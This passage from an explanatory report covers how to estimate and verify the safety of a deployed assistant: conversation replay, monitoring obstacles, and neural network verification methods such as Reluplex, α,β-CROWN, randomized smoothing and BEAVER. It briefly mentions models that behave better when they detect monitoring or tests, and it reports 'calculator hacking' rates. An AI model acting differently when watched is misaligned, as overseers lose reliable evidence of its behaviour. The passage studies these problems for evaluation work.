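After every update, the telephone company would in principle need to test the model on another 3 million clean conversations to support the same claim. Williams and colleagues propose replaying old conversations instead. They take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and have another model grade it. Because the users' messages are real, the detector classified these conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real traffic.

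Researchers compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the main predictions before looking at the outcomes. Across several releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, with 1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 replies and 35.2 observed. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not accurately reproduce the software around the model. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the method.

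Replaying a million old conversations with a new model has only about a 10% chance of producing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that the previous model lacked. Outside evaluators have the added problem that the best data are private. In one study, using a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

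### Monitoring in use

Monitoring applies to the version in service and the inputs customers actually send, but a person or program still has to recognise the leaks. If staff read 200 of the 50,000 conversations each day and 1 in 10,000 contains a leak, then on average the assistant leaks five times a day and staff find one leak every 50 days.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST, March 2026) collects obstacles to monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers. It records what practitioners and researchers find difficult, but does not measure how often each obstacle causes monitoring to fail. Several of these obstacles would affect the telephone company.

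| Obstacle | What it could mean for the telephone company |
|---|---|
| Missing ground truth | Nobody has marked which replies contain a leak, and marking them is slow and expensive. |
| Drift | Customers' questions change gradually, and no agreed threshold triggers a review. |
| Fragmented logs | The model, the database lookup and the filters keep separate records, perhaps at different firms. |
| Privacy | Staff who check for leaks have to read customers' personal data. |
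| Cost and staffing | Human review cannot keep up as the number of conversations grows. |
| Pace of change | The supplier updates the model before the company has enough data on the old version. |
| Deceptive behaviour | A model that detects the monitoring may behave better while it lasts. |

Rao and colleagues also report that companies have little incentive to share incidents. The supplier offered six months of another client's logs as evidence at the start, so that client may have withheld its worst cases. Its customers may also ask different questions from the telephone company's. The telephone company's own logs would be better evidence but, like Waymo's miles, they accumulate only after launch, and any leak found in them has already exposed somebody's data.

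## How is a property of a neural network proved?

Formal verification can rule out failures before launch, even on inputs that nobody has tried. For a neural network, whoever wants the proof supplies the network N, a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that

N(x) lies in Y for every x in X

or to find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, such as every combination of speeds and distances between certain limits, so the verifier cannot try them one at a time.

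CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring the use of neural networks to control its accelerators and cooling towers. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues review the available methods and report that most tools handle only a local version of the problem, in which X consists of slightly changed versions of one chosen input.

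### Collision avoidance for drones

A standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two further quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height, determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

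The developers of such systems had tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that this is not enough, because a network could give wrong advice somewhere between the tested points. They wrote a verifier and used it to check ten properties. One of them has this specification:

- X: the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Its speed is at least 960 feet per second, and the drone's is at least 980.
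- Y: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The verifier proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours in total. The proof covers every real number in those ranges. But at these speeds the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting, so the property is only a small part of what a pilot would mean by "safe". It also concerns only a single piece of advice, and whether following that advice avoids a collision depends on how the aircraft move afterwards. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

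Another property failed for one network. The verifier found an input for which the advice was inconsistent with the original table, confirming a fault that had also appeared in simulations. A further property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It was false for 35 of 36 networks, but on reflection the researchers accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the problem was with the specification.

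Verifiers most often check local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if changing each number in x by at most δ never changes the label the network gives. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs of one ACAS Xu network. At one input, the verifier proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05, so the largest distance at which the network is robust lies between the two. At another, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 4 hours for δ = 0.1.

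A network can be locally robust at an input and still give the wrong output there. For example, a network that recommends a left turn at x and at every neighbouring input is locally robust at x, even if it should recommend a right turn. Proving local robustness at five inputs also doesn't prove it at a sixth.

### Three methods on one small network

The main methods all work on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and its output is

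y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the inputs of the two ReLUs. Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 2.5.

**Interval bounds.** The verifier calculates a range for each number in the network, one layer at a time. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5. It is loose because the verifier treats z₁ and z₂ as independent, although both depend on x₂. They can't both be 2, since z₁ is 2 only if x₂ = 1 and z₂ is 2 only if x₂ = −1.

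**Linear relaxation.** The verifier replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. On the range from −2 to 2, such a line is

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2

It touches the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. Adding the lines for z₁ and z₂ gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The bound is better because x₂ remains in the formula long enough to cancel out. It is still above 2.5.

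**Splitting.** A ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero, so the network is exactly linear once the verifier knows the signs of z₁ and z₂. There are four cases:

| Sign of z₁ | Sign of z₂ | Output y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive or zero | positive or zero | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive or zero | negative or zero | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| negative or zero | positive or zero | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| negative or zero | negative or zero | 0 | 0 |

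The maximum is therefore exactly 2, which the network reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example. This proves y ≤ 2.5.

### Sound, complete and "unknown"

The three methods give different answers to the same questions about this network.

| Claim | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 4 | proved | proved | proved |
| y ≤ 3.5 | unknown | proved | proved |
| y ≤ 2.5 | unknown | unknown | proved |
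| y ≤ 1.5 | unknown | unknown | false, because y = 2 at (1, 0) |

All three methods are sound, which means they never declare a false property proved. The bounds they calculate may be too high but never too low. Only splitting is complete, which means it settles every property given enough time. An incomplete method can return "unknown" for a true claim, such as y ≤ 2.5, or for a false one, such as y ≤ 1.5, so that result is not evidence of a fault.

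Complete verifiers also return "unknown" in practice, because their users set a time limit. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, as returning true, false, or unknown, with unknown meaning that time ran out or the program could not decide. In the ACAS Xu study, the program timed out on one of the ten properties, leaving it undecided. The property was that a particular network would never advise a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height, and its X covered almost every position and speed.

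The answer "false" is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on the counterexample. A search program may find one without any proof technique, for example by changing an input step by step in whichever direction makes the output worse, but a failed search does not prove that the property holds. The answer "proved" is harder to check because there is no single input to test, so its value depends on the verifier being sound. The organisers of the field's annual competition try to encourage soundness through the scoring. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong one.

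### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method to networks with ReLUs. The simplex method is a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, and a network without ReLUs could be written as such a list. Reluplex can handle ReLUs without splitting on every one.

To test the claim y ≤ 1.5 on the small network, Reluplex looks for an input with a higher output. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input z and its output a, and temporarily allows them to disagree. What remains is linear: z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = a₁ + a₂. A simplified run, looking for y of at least 1.6, starts with every variable at zero and repairs one violation at a time:

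1. y is too small, so the program raises a₁ to 1.6, and y becomes 1.6.
2. Now a₁ is 1.6 but z₁ is 0, so they disagree. The program sets x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.6, which makes z₁ equal to 1.6.
3. This changes z₂ to 0.4, while a₂ is still 0. The program raises a₂ to 0.4, and y becomes 2.

Everything now agrees, and the input (1, 0.6) is a counterexample. The program did not need to split any ReLU into cases.

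If the claim is y ≤ 2.5, no series of repairs can succeed, because there is no counterexample. When Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits on that ReLU and treats the two signs as separate problems. If z₁ is negative or zero, then a₁ is 0 and a₂ is at most 2, so y cannot exceed 2.5, which rules out a counterexample in that case. The claim is proved once every case ends in a contradiction.

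Reluplex often had to split on only about 10% of the 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network, because the ranges it had derived fixed the signs of the others. Katz and colleagues also gave eight simple queries to a commercial optimisation program and to four general-purpose solvers for logical formulas about numbers. The optimisation program solved three, apparently those that needed no splitting, and none of the four solvers solved more than two within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

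Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex and has grown into a broader framework for analysing networks.

### CROWN and α,β-CROWN

A second family of tools starts from linear relaxation. CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with a line above or below it, depending on whether the ReLU raises or lowers the output. It then expresses the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats these steps until it has a linear formula in the inputs. The maximum of a linear formula over a range of inputs is easy to calculate. This calculation gave x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 for the small network.

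The verifier can choose among several lower lines, because the ReLU lies on or above the line αz for every α between 0 and 1. In the small network, taking α = 1 for both ReLUs gives y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, while taking α = 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is the exact minimum. A version called α-CROWN adjusts the α values automatically to get the best bound it can find. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a poor choice makes the result weaker but not wrong.

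*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classes interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN as sound but incomplete. They become complete if the verifier combines them with branch and bound. The verifier first calculates a bound for the whole problem. If that bound is too loose to decide whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem in two, calculates a bound for each half, and keeps splitting only the parts still undecided.

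For the claim y ≤ 2.5, the first bound on the small network is 3, so the verifier splits on the sign of z₁. If z₁ is negative or zero, the first ReLU outputs zero and the line for the second gives y ≤ 2, which proves the claim for that half without a split on z₂. In the other half the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on the sign of z₂ and gets a bound of 2 in both parts. It has then examined three final cases instead of four. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, each half that the verifier proves early saves it from examining an enormous number of cases.

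The verifier can also split the inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes this for control problems with few inputs. The range of each z is smaller within each piece, so the line fits the ReLU more closely. If the verifier cuts the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5, the three bounds on y are

- 1.33 for x₁ from −1 to 0,
- 1.8 for x₁ from 0 to 0.5,
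- 2.4 for x₁ from 0.5 to 1.

The largest of these is 2.4, which proves that y ≤ 2.5. But this kind of splitting would never prove y ≤ 2, even though that claim is also true. However small the pieces are, z₂ can still take either sign in the piece that contains the point (1, 1), and the line there stays slightly above the ReLU.

Splitting on a ReLU has a complication that splitting the inputs does not. Consider the case where z₁ and z₂ are both positive or zero, so that y = 2x₁. If the verifier now looks for the minimum of 2x₁ over all the inputs, it gets −2, at inputs that do not belong to this case. It has to take the signs into account. *Beta-CROWN*, a 2021 paper, introduced a fast way to do so. For any numbers β₁ and β₂ that are not negative, every input in this case satisfies

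y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂

because the verifier has only subtracted amounts that cannot be negative. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 2x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0, so y ≥ 0. Earlier methods solved a separate linear optimisation problem for every case. With β, the verifier can calculate bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

α,β-CROWN combines all of these techniques, and for smaller networks it also uses mixed integer programming, in which each ReLU gets an extra variable that must be 0 or 1 and records the sign of its input. It took first place in the 2026 competition.

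### Why exact verification is hard

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that verification would reduce to linear programming if a network had no ReLUs or other nonlinear functions. Computers can solve very large linear programs, but each ReLU doubles the number of possible cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

There is strong reason to doubt that any algorithm can avoid most of those cases for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one of them would provide a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. "Fast"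 means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof turns a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for every letter so that all the conditions hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check this condition:

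1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 in every other case. The network calculates this for each of the n conditions and adds up the results. Its output is n only if all the conditions hold, so a counterexample to the claim "the output is always below n" is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. Setting every input to ½ would also give n, so the construction adds ReLUs that restrict each input to values close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

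Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that it is NP-hard even to approximate a ReLU network's maximum output to within any fixed factor. Interval bounds are quick to calculate because they come with no guarantee of how close they are to the true maximum.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) rules out a general result that hard networks are rare exceptions, with parameters so finely balanced that a little random noise would make them easy to verify. Suppose an opponent chooses a network with one hidden layer, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 then changes every parameter. Under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier has a fast average running time for every network the opponent might choose.

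These theorems are about the worst case. They imply that no future tool will be both exact and fast on all ReLU networks unless, contrary to common belief, NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. They do not imply that a particular network is hard to verify, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no such claim about typical trained networks. For the head-on ACAS Xu property above, Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network on average, out of 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. The theorems also don't limit sound but incomplete methods, which can be fast on any network if their users accept the answer "unknown". They can't be used to predict which networks will be easy, either. Reluplex averaged eleven minutes per network on the head-on property, but it spent more than four days in total on another property and still timed out on 4 of the 45 networks.

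### Rounding errors

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the order of operations can affect the result. In double precision, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

Rounding affects the verifier as well as the network. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would usually make each step at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error at regular intervals and restores its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

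A verifier can account for its own rounding and still be wrong about the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the attack matters most to a buyer who does not trust the supplier. It also shows that deployed software can differ from the mathematical model in the proof even if the parameters are identical.

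Rounding has also caused disputes about counterexamples. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could receive credit for refuting a property that another had correctly proved. Since 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of reference software. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it keeps its points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof.

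### Randomized smoothing

Another approach combines a proof with sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any classifier f, such as a network that labels photographs. Given a photograph x, g returns the label that f gives most often across all versions of x with random noise added to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

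Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common label, A, to a noisy copy of x. If pA is above one half, then g gives the label A to every photograph that differs from x by less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is the point with 99% of the area under the curve to its left, about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The difference between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A difference of 1 is enough to change one value from black to white, or 100 values by 0.1 each.

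The theorem holds because moving the photograph a short distance also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst way in which f could behave. The most damaging f divides the space of photographs with a flat boundary at right angles to the change and gives a different label to everything beyond it. If the change has length d, the probability of label A falls to no less than

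Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

In the example, a change of length 1 leaves at least 63% of the copies with label A. At length 1.16, that minimum falls to 50%, and g might change its answer. The calculation requires no assumptions about f, so f can be a network of any size and design. This is a great advantage over verifiers that have to analyze every ReLU.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a real network, however, so the procedure estimates it. It labels 100 noisy copies to guess A, then labels 100,000 fresh ones and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to find a lower limit for pA. The second set must be fresh because A may have been the most common label in the first set partly by luck. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it puts the limit into the formula in place of pA. At a confidence level of 99.9%, which most of the experiments use, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies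 get label A, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius is 1.145.

For that photograph, the support for each claim is different:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| If pA is at least 0.989, no change shorter than 1.145 alters g's label | Proof |
| pA is at least 0.989 | Sampling, with 99.9% confidence |
| A is the right label | None from this procedure |
| f itself gives the label A to every photograph within the radius | None from this procedure |

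The result is a worst-case guarantee over all changes within the radius, including those an attacker chooses, but it holds only with a stated confidence. Certifying 50,000 photographs this way may produce up to 50 wrong certificates on average.

The sampling is more trustworthy than in most tests of AI systems because the evaluator generates the noise. The samples therefore come from the right distribution, as long as the random number generator works. A tester of the telephone company's assistant, by contrast, has to assume that the trial conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Future photographs can come from any source, because each gets its own certificate.

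The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the label A, the lower limit for pA is slightly below 1, so the radius for σ = 0.5 cannot exceed 1.9. A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million copies, all labelled A. More noise gives a larger radius for the same pA but makes the photographs harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. For a radius of 3, which required stronger noise, the figure was 12%.

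Each of these certificates took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying all 50,000 images in the test set would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. To save time, it proposes training a second network to predict the result of the sampling, with a correction based on conformal prediction. This method may therefore require exchangeable data, an assumption that ordinary smoothing does not need.

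An operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy g instead of f. g also has no exact formula, so the operator's software labels a number of noisy copies of each photograph and abstains if the most common label's lead could be due to chance. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who cannot change the label within the certified radius may still be able to make the software abstain, with a change just inside the radius that leaves label A with barely more than half of the copies.

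## How far does formal verification reach for large models?

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex spent days on a single property of the ACAS Xu networks. At the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within a 116-second limit. But an ACAS Xu network has only 13,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

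### What verifiers can handle today

Ladner and colleagues report the results of 13 competing programs. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But almost a third of the problems involved networks with about 4,000 parameters, and the results for larger networks were mixed.

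| Problem set | Parameters per network | Input numbers that vary | Average time limit | Settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| CORA | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

In the CORA and CIFAR-100 sets, the property is the local robustness of an image classifier. A cGAN network generates an image of a car at a requested distance and then estimates the distance from the image, and the property is that the estimate is close to the requested distance. The cGAN networks are the largest in the table, but only five input numbers vary, so a verifier can split their ranges into small pieces. Splitting the ranges of all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-100 image would produce far too many pieces.

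The shares in the last column don't describe typical inputs, because the people who propose the problems select the inputs. For CIFAR-100, they left out images for which a quick CROWN calculation was enough.

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from allowing changes to one pixel of a photograph to allowing changes to every pixel. The competition also includes two transformers, the type of network used for language models, which classify small photographs. They have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers modified them to make verification easier. They classify about 60% of photographs correctly, choosing among ten classes. The property to be verified is again local robustness, for changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel value.

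Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model from 2024, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGGNet-16 and nearly a million times as many as the competition's transformers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, with some loss of accuracy. One such network in the competition labels 85% of small photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that the label was correct and robust to changes of 2/255 for only 60% of photographs, and it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 14%. Networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255 correctly labeled only about 57% of unchanged photographs.

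### Dividing the work between processors

A verifier needs memory for the network and for its own calculations, and most tools require all of it to fit on one graphics processor. In June 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* described two ways to split the memory load between two processors.

Tensor parallelism gives each processor half of the network's weights and half of the verifier's intermediate results. It reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 GB on a network with about a billion parameters. That network is much larger than VGGNet-16, but it has only one hidden layer, and the experiment measured memory use without proving a useful property. With more layers, the method gives looser bounds because it uses interval arithmetic for part of the calculation. Its lower bound was up to 5.6 below the single-processor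 bound on a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and up to 792 below it on one with six layers. Proving that a label is robust requires showing that its score stays above the others, so an error of 792 would usually make the bound useless.

The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, stores half of the weights on each processor and assembles each layer's weights only when the calculation reaches that layer. It produces the same bounds as a single processor. On wide networks, it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. It barely helped complete verification, where the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN use most of the memory, about 1.5 GB for a network with 1.5 MB of weights. The researchers also ran the method on one of the competition's small transformers and used it to prove a property of one CIFAR-100 network. They now want to divide the slopes between processors too, which would allow somewhat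 larger networks, but each proof would require as much calculation as before.

### Too many texts to check

In principle, a computer could settle any precise question about a fixed language model with a limited input length by trying every prompt. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. A billion computers, each checking a billion prompts a second, would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to try them all.

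Image verifiers avoid this problem by covering a continuous range of inputs in one calculation. The range has a natural meaning for photographs, because changing every pixel value slightly gives nearly the same picture. The sentence "What is my balance?" has no equally natural range around it, because changing one word can reverse the meaning and a paraphrase may share no words with the original. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, name the lack of such a range as one of two main obstacles to verifying transformers that classify text.

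One workaround is to use the numbers that a language model converts a sentence into. For the competition's safeNLP problems, researchers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and reworded each in several ways. A language model converted every version into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box containing all the versions of a sentence. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives the same label throughout the box. Such classifiers are the 4,000-parameter networks that make up almost a third of the competition. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and another paraphrase may fall outside the box.

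The other obstacle that Kezins and colleagues name is depth. Each layer adds some error to a verifier's bounds, and the errors accumulate. If each layer of an 80-layer model doubled the width of the bounds, the final bounds would be about 10²⁴ times too wide. They would still be correct, but too loose to prove anything. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT, works on tighter approximations for GPT-type models.

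Even a tight bound on the network's output covers only one token, so a proof about a whole reply has to account for every possible continuation.

### No formula for harm

A verifier also needs a property that a program can evaluate, such as "the label does not change." "The reply is harmless" doesn't qualify, since harmfulness has no complete formal specification, as *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges.

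Part of the difficulty is that harm depends on facts outside the text. Suppose the telephone company's assistant writes, "The router went to 14 Mill Lane." The reply helps the customer who ordered the router, but it could endanger her if the reader is a former partner who has got into her account. A property defined only on the reply's text must permit the reply in both cases or forbid it in both.

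Some properties cannot be verified in every case, even when they are clearly defined. For example, no program can decide correctly for every piece of code whether it is secure. In practice, researchers replace the property they care about with a narrower one that a program can check. Wadhwa and colleagues use a list of email addresses for privacy, a set of suspicious code patterns for security, and the score from another neural network, Detoxify, for toxicity. A proof that replies are non-toxic in this sense covers only Detoxify's scores, so the replies could still include sarcastic insults if Detoxify misses them.

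Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks rely on the same checkers, so an unreliable checker undermines ordinary testing too. That is fair, but testers can read a sample of the replies and notice what the checker missed. A proof is useful because it also covers the replies that nobody will read.

### When the running program differs from the proof

Szász and colleagues built special networks that exploited rounding errors to fool verifiers, but rounding can also invalidate proofs about ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to an already trained image classifier that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims.

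A proof with a wide margin may still hold despite such rounding errors, but rounding is coarser in language models than in most verified networks. Their operators often use a 16-bit number format in which 256 + 1 gives 256. Many also compress the parameters further to save memory. This changes the network, so a proof about the original parameters would not automatically apply.

The verifier can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth; 58 for nnenum, another established tool; and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, at least partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. To catch such errors, the organisers include problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. They eventually want to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can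 check.

The verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but its developers don't claim that it does so on the graphics processors it uses for large networks.

### Bounding every reply to one prompt

Wadhwa and colleagues first posted BEAVER in December 2025 and have since revised the paper. For a single prompt, BEAVER calculates bounds on the probability that the model's reply satisfies a property. Like Nazeri and colleagues' program, it searches the tree of possible replies. But it adds up the acceptable replies as well as the harmful ones, so it can bound the probability from both sides:

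P(acceptable replies found) ≤ P(acceptable) ≤ 1 − P(harmful replies found)

Suppose BEAVER has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 70% and leaking ones with a total of 5%. The remaining 25% belongs to replies it hasn't finished exploring, so the probability of a reply without a leak is between 70% and 95%. BEAVER next takes the most probable unfinished reply and runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The bounds can only get tighter, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer runs to resolve every reply above a chosen probability.

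They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than anything in the competition. There were 300 prompts for each of three properties:

- Privacy: a reply of up to 16 tokens contains none of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked collection.
- Code security: up to 32 tokens of added code match none of the suspicious patterns.
- Toxicity: Detoxify gives neither a reply of up to 32 tokens nor any beginning of it a score of 0.5 or more.

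Each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. BEAVER certified a prompt as "risky" if it could prove that the property holds with probability below 90%, and as "safe" if it could prove that this probability is at least 90%. These are the results for toxicity.

| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Average bounds on the probability of a non-toxic reply |
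|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 68% to 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 57% to 79% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 3% to 32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 0.4% to 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 2% to 24% |

Under this definition, a "safe" prompt may still produce a toxic reply one time in ten. That threshold is far too lenient for the telephone company, but BEAVER could not verify a much stricter one with these settings because it leaves too much of the probability unresolved. The unresolved share averaged 22% for Qwen3-4B, the safest model in the table. To save time, BEAVER also sets aside the least likely tokens at each step. These may hold 1% of the probability or more, which BEAVER has to count as unresolved.

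The paper reports that BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling. But that method only adds up the probabilities of the different replies it has drawn and uses no statistics. An ordinary statistical test does nearly as well on prompts this bad. On average, at least 76% of Llama-3.3-70B's replies were toxic. A tester who draws 20 replies to such a prompt will almost certainly see at least seven toxic ones, which would happen only 0.2% of the time if the true rate were 10%. This test takes at most 640 runs of the model, compared with an average of 511 for BEAVER. BEAVER's main advantage on such prompts is that its answer has no risk of sampling error.

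A certificate for one prompt does not cover any other, so the problem of covering 10⁵⁰ prompts remains. Wadhwa and colleagues address it statistically by treating their 300 prompts as a random sample and applying the Clopper–Pearson method. They find with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models. This is a firm finding of danger, but a corresponding finding of safety would require knowing the operational profile and making all the assumptions of ordinary testing.

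Long replies are another limit, because the tree grows with every token. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains at random for each prompt and used BEAVER to bound only the answer after each chain. Among chains whose draft code passed the security check, 49% in one model and 22% in the other led to answers that BEAVER certified as risky, and reading the chains would have missed these violations.

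BEAVER's bounds apply only to the exact parameters tested, at temperature 1. They also treat the computed token probabilities as exact, although a different processor could round them differently. Calculating the bounds requires access to those probabilities, so a telephone company that rents its model over the internet may be unable to run BEAVER.

### Certificates for guardrail classifiers

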